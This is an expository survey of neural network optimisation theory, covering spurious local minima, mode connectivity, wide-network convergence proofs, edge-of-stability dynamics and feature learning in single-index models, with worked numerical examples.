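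For every k from 6 to 20, Safran and Shamir proved that a student of the same size as its teacher has spurious (non-global) local minima. They ran gradient descent until it reached a point where the gradient was nearly zero but the loss was clearly above zero. Then they used exact computer arithmetic to show that the Hessian's eigenvalues there were all positive, by a large enough margin to guarantee a local minimum very close by. In their example for k = 6, five of the student's ReLUs nearly match five of the teacher's, but the sixth points away from the teacher's remaining ReLU, and the other five each compensate for part of the resulting error.

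They also measured how often gradient descent ended in such a place, using 1,000 random starts for each combination of sizes.

| ReLUs in the teacher | Runs stuck, student of the same size | Runs stuck, student with one extra ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 73% | 1.5% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

No run got stuck when the student had two or more extra ReLUs, though Safran and Shamir tried only students with up to 20 ReLUs. The proof for a teacher with perpendicular weight vectors carries over to nearly all teachers with random weight vectors in high dimension, because those vectors are nearly perpendicular.

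High dimension alone does not easily explain these results. When teacher and student both had 20 ReLUs, the student had 400 weights, and 94% of the runs got stuck in a true minimum. By the coin-toss argument, the chance that a critical point is a minimum would be about 10^−120. The chance of getting stuck also rose with the size of the network, whereas in the spin-glass picture larger networks do better. Giving the student more units than the task required did help.

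These local minima have low loss, however. At k = 20, the stuck runs had an average loss of 0.033. A student network that always output the average target value would have a loss of about 3.4, so the stuck networks still accounted for about 99% of the variation in the targets.

*Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) explains part of the effect of extra neurons. It proves that adding one or two neurons turns several infinite families of symmetric spurious minima into saddles, because the larger network has new directions in which the loss falls. But *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) proves that extra neurons also remove convexity near the solution. The loss is bowl-shaped around the global minima when the student has as many neurons as the teacher (n = k), but it isn't even locally convex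 there once the student has more. In most directions the loss still slopes down towards the minimum, and under some technical conditions this is enough to guarantee convergence, so convexity near the solution is evidently a poor guide to how easily gradient descent will find it.

### Paths between solutions

In 2014 Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe measured the loss along the straight line from a network's initial weights to its trained weights. The loss usually fell steadily along the line, though later tests found exceptions, for instance with large learning rates. The experiment shows that a path of steadily falling loss often connects a random start to a good solution. It doesn't explain how gradient descent finds that solution, because training doesn't follow the line, and nobody can draw the line until training has finished.

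Along the straight line between two separately trained networks, by contrast, the loss is low at both ends and usually very high in the middle. But in 2018 Garipov and colleagues, and independently Draxler and colleagues, found curved paths between such networks on which the loss stays low all the way. Garipov and colleagues' method holds the two end points still, places a bend between them, and uses gradient descent to move the bend until the average loss along the path is low. A single bend was often enough. Researchers call the existence of these low-loss paths mode connectivity, where a mode is one of the solutions.

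Some of the hills on the straight lines come from the order in which the hidden units are numbered. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of 100 units can be ordered in 100! (about 10^158) ways, and each ordering is a different point in the landscape with the same loss.

The rule "1.5 times the input" shows how this creates a hill. One network that computes it is 1.5 · max(0, x) − 1.5 · max(0, −x). A second network has the same two units in the opposite order. Halfway between the two, each input weight is the average of 1 and −1, and each output weight is the average of 1.5 and −1.5. All four weights are therefore zero, and the halfway network outputs zero for every x, even though both original networks compute the rule exactly. Reordering the second network's units to match the first makes the two networks identical,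 which removes the hill.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most solutions SGD finds for large networks would have a straight low-loss line between them if their units were matched up. In 2022 Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa matched the units of separately trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and found lines along which the loss did not rise, but only when the networks were much wider than usual. For narrower networks, the loss still rose between the solutions. It is not clear whether better matching would remove this rise or whether those solutions really are further apart.

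Neuron numbering isn't an issue when two networks share the first part of their training and then continue with different random batches. Frankle and colleagues found in 2020 that, after a short period of shared training, loss stays low along the straight line between the final networks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) examines larger groups of such networks and the whole region between them. If the networks separated late enough, the network at the centre of the region performed better than those at its corners. For one small convolutional network, the region had more than 300 corners and extended in as many dimensions as that many points can span.

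The solutions that SGD reaches in practice are therefore not isolated minima. Yunis writes that mode connectivity "defies explanation entirely" and contradicts common theoretical accounts. The thesis suggests an explanation based on how the singular values of the weight matrices (the factors by which each matrix stretches its inputs along certain directions) change during training, but this explanation rests on experiments, not a proof.

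### Very wide networks

Gradient descent provably drives the training loss of very wide networks to zero. The proof tracks the errors on the training examples, so it doesn't require knowing where the minima and saddles are.

Suppose there are n training examples. Let rᵢ be the error on example i, the output h(xᵢ) minus its target, and let the loss L be half the sum of the squared errors. Write gᵢ for the gradient of the output h(xᵢ) with respect to the weights. If the steps are so small that the weights change continuously, which is called gradient flow, then

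dw/dt = −(r₁g₁ + r₂g₂ + … + rₙgₙ).

The targets don't change, so the error on example i changes as fast as the output does, at the rate gᵢ · dw/dt. This gives

drᵢ/dt = −(Kᵢ₁r₁ + Kᵢ₂r₂ + … + Kᵢₙrₙ), where Kᵢⱼ = gᵢ · gⱼ.

For all the errors together, this is

dr/dt = −Kr.

The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. Its entry Kᵢⱼ measures how much correcting the model's output on example j also changes its output on example i.

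K never has negative eigenvalues. Suppose that its smallest eigenvalue stays at or above some positive number λ during training. The loss changes at the rate r · dr/dt = −r · Kr, which is at most −λ|r|², or −2λL. Therefore

L(t) ≤ L(0) · e^(−2λt),

and the loss falls exponentially to zero.

The little network can get stuck, depending on its weights. At w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, the gradient of the output for x = 2 is (1, 2), so K is the single number 1² + 2² = 5 and the error shrinks. At w₁ = −1, the gradient is zero, so K is zero and the error never changes. If x = −2 is added as a second training example, K has a zero eigenvalue even at w₁ = 1, because the output for x = −2 is zero and small changes in the weights don't affect it.

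The equation dr/dt = −Kr holds for a network of any width. But K depends on the weights, so its smallest eigenvalue could fall to zero as they change. A large width prevents this by keeping K nearly constant. In a network with one hidden layer of m units and an output divided by √m, K is an average over the units, so for large m it is almost the same for every random start. If every unit's weights move by about 1/√m in a direction that reduces the errors, the output changes by about m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1. This is enough to correct the errors, but each unit's weights move so little that K hardly changes.

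Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, gives a general condition under which such an argument works. Suppose that everywhere within a distance R of the starting weights, the squared length of the gradient is at least α times the loss. Gradient flow that starts with loss L₀ can then travel a total distance of at most 2√(L₀/α). If that distance is less than R, the flow stays in the region where the assumption holds and converges to a point there with zero loss. The proof doesn't assume that such a point exists.

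In the lazy regime, the weights hardly move, so the inner features hardly change. Bach thinks this regime has little real effect in deep learning.

### How wide the proofs need the network to be

The first proofs of this kind required enormous widths. In 2018 Du, Zhai, Póczos and Singh proved convergence for networks with one hidden layer, whose width must grow as n⁶ and also depends on the smallest eigenvalue of K. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, n⁶ is about 10^28. Microsoft Research's *A Deep Learning Theory* describes a proof that covers SGD on deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and requires the number of parameters to be polynomial in n.

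Later work has lowered the requirements, but Chatterjee notes that much of it still requires width to grow at least in proportion to n. For CIFAR10, that means about 50,000 units in a layer. Zhang and colleagues' fully connected network could fit even random labels with 512 units in each hidden layer.

K can't have more nonzero eigenvalues than the network has parameters. Zhang and colleagues' network had ten outputs for each of 50,000 images, which makes 500,000 errors to correct, and it had 1.74 million parameters. So all of K's eigenvalues could have been positive throughout training, and the proof's mechanism might be at work at a much smaller width than the proof requires. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest had 1,000 outputs for each of 1.2 million images, which makes 1.2 billion errors, but only 60 million parameters. Most of K's eigenvalues were therefore zero, and an argument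 that requires them all to be positive can't explain why the training went well.

In 2018, Chizat and Bach proved a different theorem that allows the units to move. As the number of units in a single hidden layer tends to infinity, gradient flow converges to the global optimum, provided the initial weights point in all directions. Bach calls this result "only qualitative" because it doesn't specify how many units are enough or how long training takes.

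Bach also reports a 2025 result, with Dana and Pillaud-Vivien, that requires far fewer units. With one hidden layer and almost uncorrelated inputs, a width on the order of log(n) is enough for n training examples, whatever the labels are. For 50,000 examples, log(n) is about 11. However, random inputs must have on the order of n² dimensions or more, which is 2.5 billion here, while a CIFAR10 image has 3,072.

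### Special starting weights and nearly optimal solutions

Chatterjee's own theorem has no width requirement, but it assumes particular starting weights. It applies to networks of any fixed depth and widths, with smooth increasing activation functions instead of ReLUs. The first layer's weights start at zero, the later hidden layers' weights all start positive, and the output layer's weights start positive and large. If the inputs are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), gradient descent with small enough steps converges to zero loss at an exponential rate.

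The positive weights prevent cancellation. The gradient for the first layer contains products of the weights in all the later layers, summed over paths. If the weights have mixed signs, these products can add up to almost zero even when no individual weight is small.

In a small synthetic experiment, Chatterjee trained networks with two hidden layers of five units each for 4,000 steps. The loss fell exponentially over several orders of magnitude from the special start, but didn't consistently reach zero from ordinary random starts. The theory has therefore produced a usable way to initialize networks, at least very small ones.

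But linear independence is a strong condition. It requires at least as many input dimensions as examples, so 50,000 images with 3,072 dimensions each can't satisfy it. It also makes the task easy, because, as Chatterjee points out, a network with just one hidden unit can then fit any labels exactly. For an ordinary random start, the theorem guarantees only a nonzero probability of success, and the proof's lower bound on that probability shrinks exponentially with the number of weights after the first layer.

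Other recent work is about reaching a near-optimal loss rather than a global minimum. One proof shows that, for certain simplified networks with one hidden layer, gradient flow from a single random start avoids, with high probability, every local minimum whose loss is far above the optimum. It ends at a critical point whose loss is very close to the optimum, and closer still for wider networks and longer training. In simulations, deeper networks trained with SGD and with Adam (a popular variant that adjusts the step size for each parameter) also ended near the optimal loss, but apparently not at a global minimum.

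This fits the other evidence well. Choromanska and colleagues expected SGD to end in a band of good minima rather than at the lowest one, and the runs that got stuck in Safran and Shamir's experiment still explained almost all of the variation. This kind of theorem may also be more useful for large language models, because they are usually trained on most of their text only a few times and never fit it exactly, so a guarantee of zero training loss would be irrelevant.

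### What no theorem covers

No existing theorem applies to an ordinary training run such as Zhang and colleagues' fully connected network on CIFAR10. That network has three hidden layers of moderate width with ReLU units, starts from ordinary random weights, and trains on random batches of real images with a step size chosen because it worked. Each of these conditions appears in some theorem, but only when the others are relaxed. Proofs that allow real images require much wider layers, while those that allow narrow layers require inputs with far more dimensions, special starting weights, or linear units.

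The step size is a problem for nearly all of these proofs. Many analyze gradient flow, where the steps are infinitely small. Chatterjee's proof covers finite steps, but its general limit on the step size is inversely proportional to the number of parameters, and in practice people don't shrink the learning rate that much as networks grow.

Bach lists as an open problem the more modest question of why two reasonably wide hidden layers are enough for training to reliably reach the global optimum.

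## How does gradient descent work at step sizes that smoothness theory forbids?

Most convergence proofs for gradient descent assume the loss is smooth, meaning its curvature is bounded, and use that bound to determine how long a step can safely be. In ordinary training, people take longer steps than that, and it still works.

### The descent lemma

The sharpness S is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, so it measures the curvature in the most strongly curved direction. Write η for the step size and ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and suppose that the sharpness never exceeds some number ℓ. If the slope stayed the same along the whole step, the loss would fall by η|∇L|². The slope does change, but a curvature of at most ℓ can take back at most ½ℓη²|∇L|² of that fall. This gives the descent lemma:

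L(new w) ≤ L(old w) − η(1 − ηℓ/2)|∇L|².

Any step size below 2/ℓ therefore lowers the loss, unless the gradient is already zero. The guaranteed fall is largest at η = 1/ℓ.

On the parabola L = Sx²/2, the limit is exact. The slope is Sx, so one step gives

new x = x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x.

The steps converge only if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, so S must be below 2/η. For a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20. If S = 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x goes from 1 to −0.5 to 0.25 and on towards zero. If S = 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5, and x grows from 1 to more than 3,000 after 20 steps. On a quadratic loss with many parameters, the loss along each eigenvector of the Hessian is a separate parabola, so a single direction with curvature above 2/η is enough to make gradient descent diverge.

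The two-parameter network failed in this way earlier, when a step size of 0.5 raised its loss from 4 to 576. The sharpness at its starting weights, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, is 10, so the step size limit there is 0.2.

### The edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness while training networks with full-batch gradient descent, which avoids the noise of random batches by computing every step from all the training examples. One network, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, had two hidden layers of 200 units each, and its units computed tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. With a step size of 2/600, small enough that the sharpness stayed below the limit of 600, the sharpness rose through almost all of training. They named this rise progressive sharpening.

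With a step size of 0.01, the limit is 200. Once the sharpness passed it, the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little further each time, as they would on a parabola. After about 215 steps, the swings were large enough to make the loss jump. Training then entered a regime called the edge of stability, in which the sharpness stayed at or just above 200 and the loss kept falling, unevenly from one step to the next but consistently over longer stretches. On a parabola, the swings would have kept growing.

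The step size sets the level at which the sharpness stops rising. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near 300. They found the same pattern in convolutional networks, in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text and in deep linear networks trained on random data. But the sharpness rises less when the network is wide or shallow, or when the task is easy. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the sharpness typically drops at the end of training.

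When Cohen and colleagues approximated gradient flow for VGG, a standard deep convolutional network, on the full CIFAR-10 training set, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the limit throughout training would require a step size below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, training took 329 steps.

The usual convergence proof fixes the bound ℓ first and then chooses a step size below 2/ℓ. In these runs, however, the sharpness depends on the step size, because it climbs until it reaches 2/η. The VGG network's initial sharpness would seem to allow any step size up to about 0.3, but at 0.16 the sharpness still climbs to 2/η. A bound of 2,227.6 would make the descent lemma valid along the path of gradient flow, but the lemma would then describe a run fifty times slower than the one people use. Proofs that the loss falls at every step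 can't describe the faster run, because its loss sometimes rises.

The proofs for very wide networks avoid this problem because they apply in the lazy regime. In that regime, the change in the Hessian during training becomes negligible as the width grows to infinity, so there is no progressive sharpening. This is another way the networks they cover differ from ordinary ones.

### How the swings limit themselves

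Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, worked out why the swings don't grow forever. A simple valley contains the main idea. Let z be the position along the valley floor, let x be the distance from the floor towards one side, and let the loss be

L = f(z) + ½S(z)x².

At each z, the cross-section is a parabola with sharpness S(z). The slope of the loss along the valley is f′(z) + ½S′(z)x². On the floor, x is zero, so only the first term remains. Away from the floor, the second term pushes z towards places where the valley is wider. The push has the same direction on both sides of the valley because x is squared, so it doesn't cancel out when x changes sign at every step.

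A quadratic approximation treats the sharpness as constant and so misses this push, which comes from the third derivatives of the loss. For a general loss, let u be the sharpest direction and let x be the displacement along it from some central point w̄. Then

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S,

where ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness. The middle term produces the swings. The last term makes every step on the loss also a small step towards lower sharpness.

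Let y be the sharpness minus 2/η. Near the limit, each step of gradient descent changes x and y approximately as follows:

new x = −(1 + ηy)x

new y = y + η(α − ½βx²)

Here α = −∇L · ∇S is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β = |∇S|². While x is tiny, y rises by ηα per step, which is progressive sharpening. When y becomes positive, x changes sign at every step and grows exponentially. Once x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall. After y becomes negative, the swings in x shrink, and the sharpness begins to rise again. The equations have the same form as a standard predator-prey model, in which the two populations rise and fall in turn.

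The two-parameter network goes through part of this cycle. Its error on the training example is r = 2w₁w₂ − 3, and its sharpness at a point of zero loss is 8(w₁² + w₂²), so minima with more unequal weights are sharper. With a step size of 0.05, the sharpness limit is 40. Suppose training starts at w₁ = 2.2 and w₂ = 0.7, near a minimum with a sharpness of about 42. The error changes sign at every step and grows in size from 0.08 to about 0.51 in 23 steps. Each step also multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − 0.04r², whereas gradient flow would leave this difference unchanged. After 23 steps the difference has dropped from 4.35 to just under 4. The minimum with a difference of 4 has a sharpness of exactly 40, so the swings then shrink and the network settles. A real network keeps sharpening, which brings it back to the limit.

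Damian and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a more detailed version of these dynamics predicts the loss, the sharpness and the weights up to small errors. The theorem covers on the order of 1/(η√α) steps, not a whole training run. It assumes that only one direction is at the limit, that progressive sharpening occurs, and that the higher derivatives are well behaved. They checked the main conditions in experiments, and the predictions closely matched the training of small fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks. But the theorem doesn't show that training converges. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, rigorously explained why training ends with a sharpness just below 2/η, but only for a simple function they constructed for the purpose.

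### The central flow

In longer runs, several eigenvalues usually reach the limit one after another. The swings along their eigenvectors then affect each other and are often chaotic. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) stopped trying to predict the individual swings and looked for the smooth path the swings center on, which they call the central flow.

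With one unstable direction, the derivation takes only a few lines. Write each position as w̄ + xu, where w̄ is now the average position over a short stretch of training. Then average the formula for the gradient over the same stretch. The swings go both ways, so x averages to zero and the middle term disappears. But x² has a positive average, σ², so the average gradient is approximately ∇L + ½σ²∇S. If one step of gradient descent counts as one unit of time, the average position follows

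dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

This is gradient flow with an added penalty on sharpness. To find σ², calculate how fast the sharpness changes along the path:

dS/dt = ∇S · dw/dt = η(α − ½σ²β).

Experiments show that the sharpness stays near 2/η, so the derivation sets this rate to zero, which gives σ² = 2α/β. (If α is negative, ordinary descent lowers the sharpness by itself, and the path returns to plain gradient flow.) The derivation therefore assumes that training stays at the edge of stability, and the central flow predicts only the path that training takes there.

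With this value of σ², the flow follows the loss gradient after removing the part that would raise the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues proved that the loss along the central flow never increases. The loss that people measure during training is higher, on average by about σ²/η, because the weights are on the sides of the valley and not at its centre. An uneven loss curve is thus the sum of a steady decline and a contribution from the swings. The step size affects both how fast the flow moves and how sharp the regions are that it may enter. (Whether the less sharp regions also predict better on new data is a separate and disputed question.)

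When several directions are unstable, σ² becomes a matrix of variances and covariances, found by solving a small optimisation problem at each moment. Cohen and colleagues tested this version on six architectures: a convolutional network, a ResNet, a Vision Transformer, an LSTM (an older network for sequences), a transformer and Mamba (a newer sequence model). The first three learned from part of CIFAR-10 and the others from an artificial sorting task. The central flow generally stayed close to the actual weights, while gradient flow moved further and further from them. For a Vision Transformer with three directions at the limit, the central flow also predicted the average size of the swings in each direction, although individual swings looked erratic.

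The formula for the swings has no constants to fit, so this is strong evidence that the averaging captures their important effects. But nobody has proved when the approximation must hold. It becomes less accurate as the step size grows and after very large spikes, and this happens more often with cross-entropy than with squared error. At very large step sizes, gradient descent can diverge in the middle of training, which the central flow never does. The experiments used small networks because computing the flow takes a lot of computing power.

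### Rod Flow and Edge Flow

Two models from 2026 describe the swings themselves with differential equations. *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) treats two consecutive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod and follows the rod's centre and extent. Regis and Chewi show that their equations give the right limit of 2/η on a parabola and the right size of swing on a simple fourth-degree curve. An example of such a curve is L = 12.5x² − 1.25x⁴, whose curvature at zero is 25. At x = 1 the slope is 20, so a step of size 0.1 times the slope leads to −1, and the next step leads back to 1, so the swings neither grow nor die out. In tests on three kinds of network, Rod Flow was about as accurate as the central flow, but Regis and Chewi started these comparisons only after the turbulent period in which the sharpness first reaches the limit.

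Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, models that period too. He uses one equation for the centre of the swings, one for their direction and one for their size x. The centre follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of the swing, and the direction turns towards the sharpest eigenvector. The size obeys

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x,

where the unit of time is now 1/η steps. Nothing in these equations holds the sharpness at 2/η. It ends up there because larger swings push the centre towards lower sharpness, as in Damian and colleagues' account. The swings take time to grow, so the sharpness first overshoots the limit and then oscillates around it before it settles. Real gradient descent does this too, whereas the central flow keeps the sharpness at exactly 2/η from the moment it arrives.

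Marion compared Edge Flow with full-batch gradient descent on four architectures trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10, and Edge Flow followed the loss and sharpness well. He also used it to study loss spikes. On a small network trained on 400 images, dividing each step of the centre into eight smaller ones suppressed the first spike while keeping the sharpness near 2/η. Starting with larger swings also reduced the spike, because the correction began sooner. These results suggest that the spikes are a side effect of taking long steps round a sharp turn, and that training doesn't need them. Marion hasn't tested these remedies on large networks and leaves a rigorous error analysis to future work.

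### Adaptive optimisers

People train most large networks with Adam or similar methods. The central-flow paper also covers RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum (the running average of past gradients that Adam follows). RMSProp divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of that parameter's gradient.

The analysis is easiest for a simplified version with one shared step size. If the step is too long for the current sharpness S, the weights start to swing and the gradients grow. Larger gradients make the method shorten its steps until the swings stop growing. On average, the step size settles at 2/S, the longest stable step at the current position. The method never calculates S, so its response to curvature is not apparent from its formula.

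At the edge of stability, the learning rate that people set by hand therefore affects the length of the step only indirectly. A higher learning rate produces larger swings, which penalize sharpness more strongly. That often slows progress at first, but it leads to regions where 2/S is larger, so the steps become longer later on. To test this, Cohen and colleagues removed only the sharpness penalty from the flow. The loss then fell more slowly over the long run, and the same happened for full RMSProp. The flow for RMSProp doesn't include momentum, and they found it somewhat less accurate than the one for gradient descent.

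### Random batches

In practice people train on random batches, and then the simple rule fails. The 2021 experiments found that under SGD the sharpness of the full loss doesn't always settle at a fixed value. Larger steps and smaller batches both keep it lower.

In *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024), Andreyev and Beneventano found a different quantity that does settle near 2/η. They measure the curvature of each batch's loss in the direction of that batch's own gradient, then average over batches. This batch sharpness rises during training and then stays around 2/η whatever the batch size. It makes sense that this curvature matters, since each step of SGD follows the gradient of one batch rather than that of the full loss. Adding generic random noise to full-batch gradient descent did not readily reproduce the effect, so the structure of the batch noise matters. Their experiments mainly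 used fixed learning rates and standard architectures, and left very large networks and batches largely unexplored.

They also left open why the sharpness of the full loss stays below 2/η. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes a mechanism for this gap. But no one has yet found a counterpart of the central flow for SGD, and one may not exist, because random batches may not leave a single smooth path for the weights to swing around.

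### Kinks in ReLU losses

The loss of a ReLU network has kinks where units switch on, so the curvature bound fails there. The kinks are an even greater problem for the third-order argument, which requires the sharpness itself to vary smoothly. Damian and colleagues' theorem and Marion's equations both assume a loss with three continuous derivatives.

Some theorems do cover ReLUs, including the 2018 convergence proof by Du, Zhai, Póczos and Singh for very wide networks. But that proof relies on very small steps and on weights that hardly move, so it doesn't apply at the edge of stability.

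In experiments, the sharpness of ReLU networks also rises and then hovers near 2/η, despite the kinks in the ReLU. But the kinks do make the central flow's predictions worse. Its accuracy fell as Cohen and colleagues gradually changed a network's units from GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, to the ReLU itself.

### Why does the sharpness rise?

Self-stabilisation explains why the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, but not why it rises. This rise, called progressive sharpening, also happens under gradient flow, where steps are infinitely small, so large steps can't be the cause.

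In the two-parameter network, the sharpness rises because the weights grow. Under gradient flow from w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, the weights must grow to raise the output from 1 to 3. The larger one weight is, the more strongly the output responds to a change in the other, so the sharpness rises from 10 to about 25. Something similar may happen in deep networks, where the output also depends on products of weights. But this doesn't explain a rise from 6.3 to 2,227.6, or why harder tasks produce more sharpening.

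Researchers have proved that progressive sharpening occurs in a few simple models, including a two-layer network. In February 2026, Regis and Chewi still described it as unexplained for realistic networks. The central flow can't explain progressive sharpening, because it takes the loss as given and uses no information about the network or data that produced the loss.

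## How does a network form features that nobody designed?

The 2012 ImageNet winner learned to detect edges, but lowering the loss doesn't always produce useful features. In the lazy regime, which most convergence proofs for very wide networks describe, a network fits its training data while its inner layers barely change from their random starting values.

### Lazy and rich training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that multiplying a network's output by a constant α can determine whether its features change during training. Before multiplying, they subtracted the network's initial output so that the output starts at zero.

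The two-parameter network shows the effect. With input 2, target 3 and starting weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, the rescaled output is α(2w₁w₂ − 1). Gradient flow brings this to the target for any positive α. With α = 1, w₁ grows to 1.55 and the hidden value rises from 2 to 3.10. With α = 100, w₁ stops at 1.006 and the hidden value at 2.01, so the feature barely changes.

With a large α, the weights only have to move a distance of about 1/α. Over such a short distance the output is almost a linear function of the weights. The curvature that a linear approximation ignores is worth about 1/α² before rescaling, so after multiplication by α the error is only about 1/α. Training then amounts to fitting a weighted sum of fixed features, one for each weight: the slope of the output with respect to that weight at the start. (This is why the neural tangent kernel hardly changes.)

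Width can unintentionally make a network lazy, as in the convergence proofs that divide the output by the square root of the width. Simon and colleagues explain that dividing by the width instead makes the weights move further, so even an infinitely wide network can learn features. They also repeated one of Chizat's experiments, training a student network of 200 ReLUs to match a teacher with three. With α = 0.1, the student's weight vectors grew and gathered around the teacher's three directions. With α = 30, they hardly moved, but the loss still fell.

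Lazy training did much worse than normal training on real images. Chizat and colleagues trained a widened VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10. It classified 89.7% of the test images correctly after normal training and 61.7% after lazy training with α = 10⁷. The accuracy of a widened ResNet fell from 91.0% to 56.7%.

These figures overstate the benefit of learned features. The lazy networks classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training images correctly, so much of their poor performance came from failing to fit the data. Chizat and colleagues also list two methods with fixed features that did much better, at 82.3% and 84.2%, even without data augmentation. The normally trained ResNet leads the better of these by about 7 percentage points, rather than 34.

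The lazy regime has some practical relevance, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model, or adapting the trained network to a new task, takes place close to it. But the features have already formed by then. Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) write in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* that there is "no comparable toolkit" for the regime in which features form. Theorists have made the most progress in that regime with very simple targets.

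### Finding one hidden direction

In the single-index model, each input x is a list of d independent numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the label is

y = g(θ · x),

where θ is an unknown direction, a vector of length 1, and g is a function of one number, called the link function. Only one of the d dimensions matters. The useful feature is θ · x, and a network that finds it has only a function of one number left to learn.

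Consider a single hidden unit that computes g(w · x), with w kept at length 1. Its overlap with the hidden direction is m = w · θ, which equals 1 when the unit has found the feature. Two random directions in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so m starts with a size of about 1/√d, which is 0.03 for d = 1000. (Assume that it starts positive.)

How strongly the gradient pulls w towards θ at such a start depends on the shape of g. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, derive this by writing g as a sum of Hermite polynomials. The first three are

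He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z.

For normally distributed inputs, Hermite polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated, and the average of Heₖ(w · x) times Heₖ(θ · x) is k! · mᵏ. A term of degree k therefore pulls the unit towards θ with a strength proportional to the slope of mᵏ, which scales as m^(k−1). Since m is small at first, the lowest-degree term other than the constant dominates. Its degree is the information exponent of g.

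The information exponent is 1 for the ReLU, 2 for z² and 3 for z³ − 3z. The plain cube z³ has exponent 1 because it contains a linear part: z³ = He₃(z) + 3He₁(z). Subtracting that part raises the exponent to 3 and makes the target much harder to learn. With d = 1000, the initial pull is about 1 for exponent 1, 0.03 for exponent 2 and 0.001 for exponent 3, up to constant factors.

For exponents of 2 or more, the pull strengthens as the overlap grows, so a small accidental overlap amplifies itself. It has to do so against noise, because the gradient from a single example has a squared length of about d, mostly in irrelevant directions. With the best step size, Damian and colleagues estimate that the overlap grows by about m^(2k−3)/d per example. For exponent 3 this is

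dm/dt = m³/d,

where t counts examples. Solving the equation from a start of 1/√d gives about d²/2 examples until m is close to 1. Three quarters of them are needed just to double the overlap, from 0.03 to 0.06 when d = 1000.

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) proved that this picture is right for one-pass SGD, which uses each example only once. For an information exponent k of 3 or more, about d^(k−1) examples suffice, up to logarithmic factors. With far fewer, the overlap stays near zero for the step sizes the theorem covers. Whenever k is at least 2, the initial search uses almost all the data, and the final approach to θ needs only about d examples. The paper's version of SGD keeps the weights at a fixed length, but *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026)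 gives a similar lower bound for ordinary SGD.

A method with fixed features needs more examples. A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of similarities between a new input and the training inputs, and a lazily trained network is equivalent to one. If the similarity measure treats all directions alike, the method can't concentrate on θ. To learn z³ − 3z, it must be able to learn any cubic polynomial of the d inputs, which has about 167 million degree-three coefficients when d = 1000. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) gives the requirement as about d³ examples or more.

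The table compares methods for the target z³ − 3z. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the large differences mean anything.

| Method | Examples needed | With d = 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel with fixed features | d³ | 1,000,000,000 |
| One-pass SGD | d² | 1,000,000 |
| One-pass SGD on a smoothed loss | d^1.5 | about 32,000 |
| SGD that reuses its batches | d | 1,000 |

Damian and colleagues' smoothed loss averages the loss over a wide neighbourhood of the current weights, which strengthens the pull toward θ relative to the noise. No method can learn θ from far fewer than d examples, because θ consists of d numbers.

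### Using the same examples again

The 2012 network was trained on each image many times. Reusing examples adds computation, but it also changes how the updates depend on the labels. Suppose a unit starts at w = 0 and takes two gradient steps on the same example. After the first step, w is a multiple of yx, so the unit's input w · x depends on the label y. In the second step, the gradient contains y multiplied by the slope of the unit's nonlinear function at that input. The second update is therefore a nonlinear function of the label and can contain terms such as y² and y³, even though the loss is the same.

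For z³ − 3z, the average of y · x is zero, so the linear correlation between label and input doesn't reveal the hidden direction. But the average of y³ · x is 324θ, which points exactly in that direction. Cubing the labels reduces the information exponent from 3 to 1.

The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent achievable by transforming the label. For a polynomial g, it is 2 if g is even and 1 otherwise, according to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). Lee and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained with reused batches, can learn any polynomial single-index target from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. This refuted an earlier conjecture that gradient descent would need about d^(k/2) examples, where k is the information exponent.

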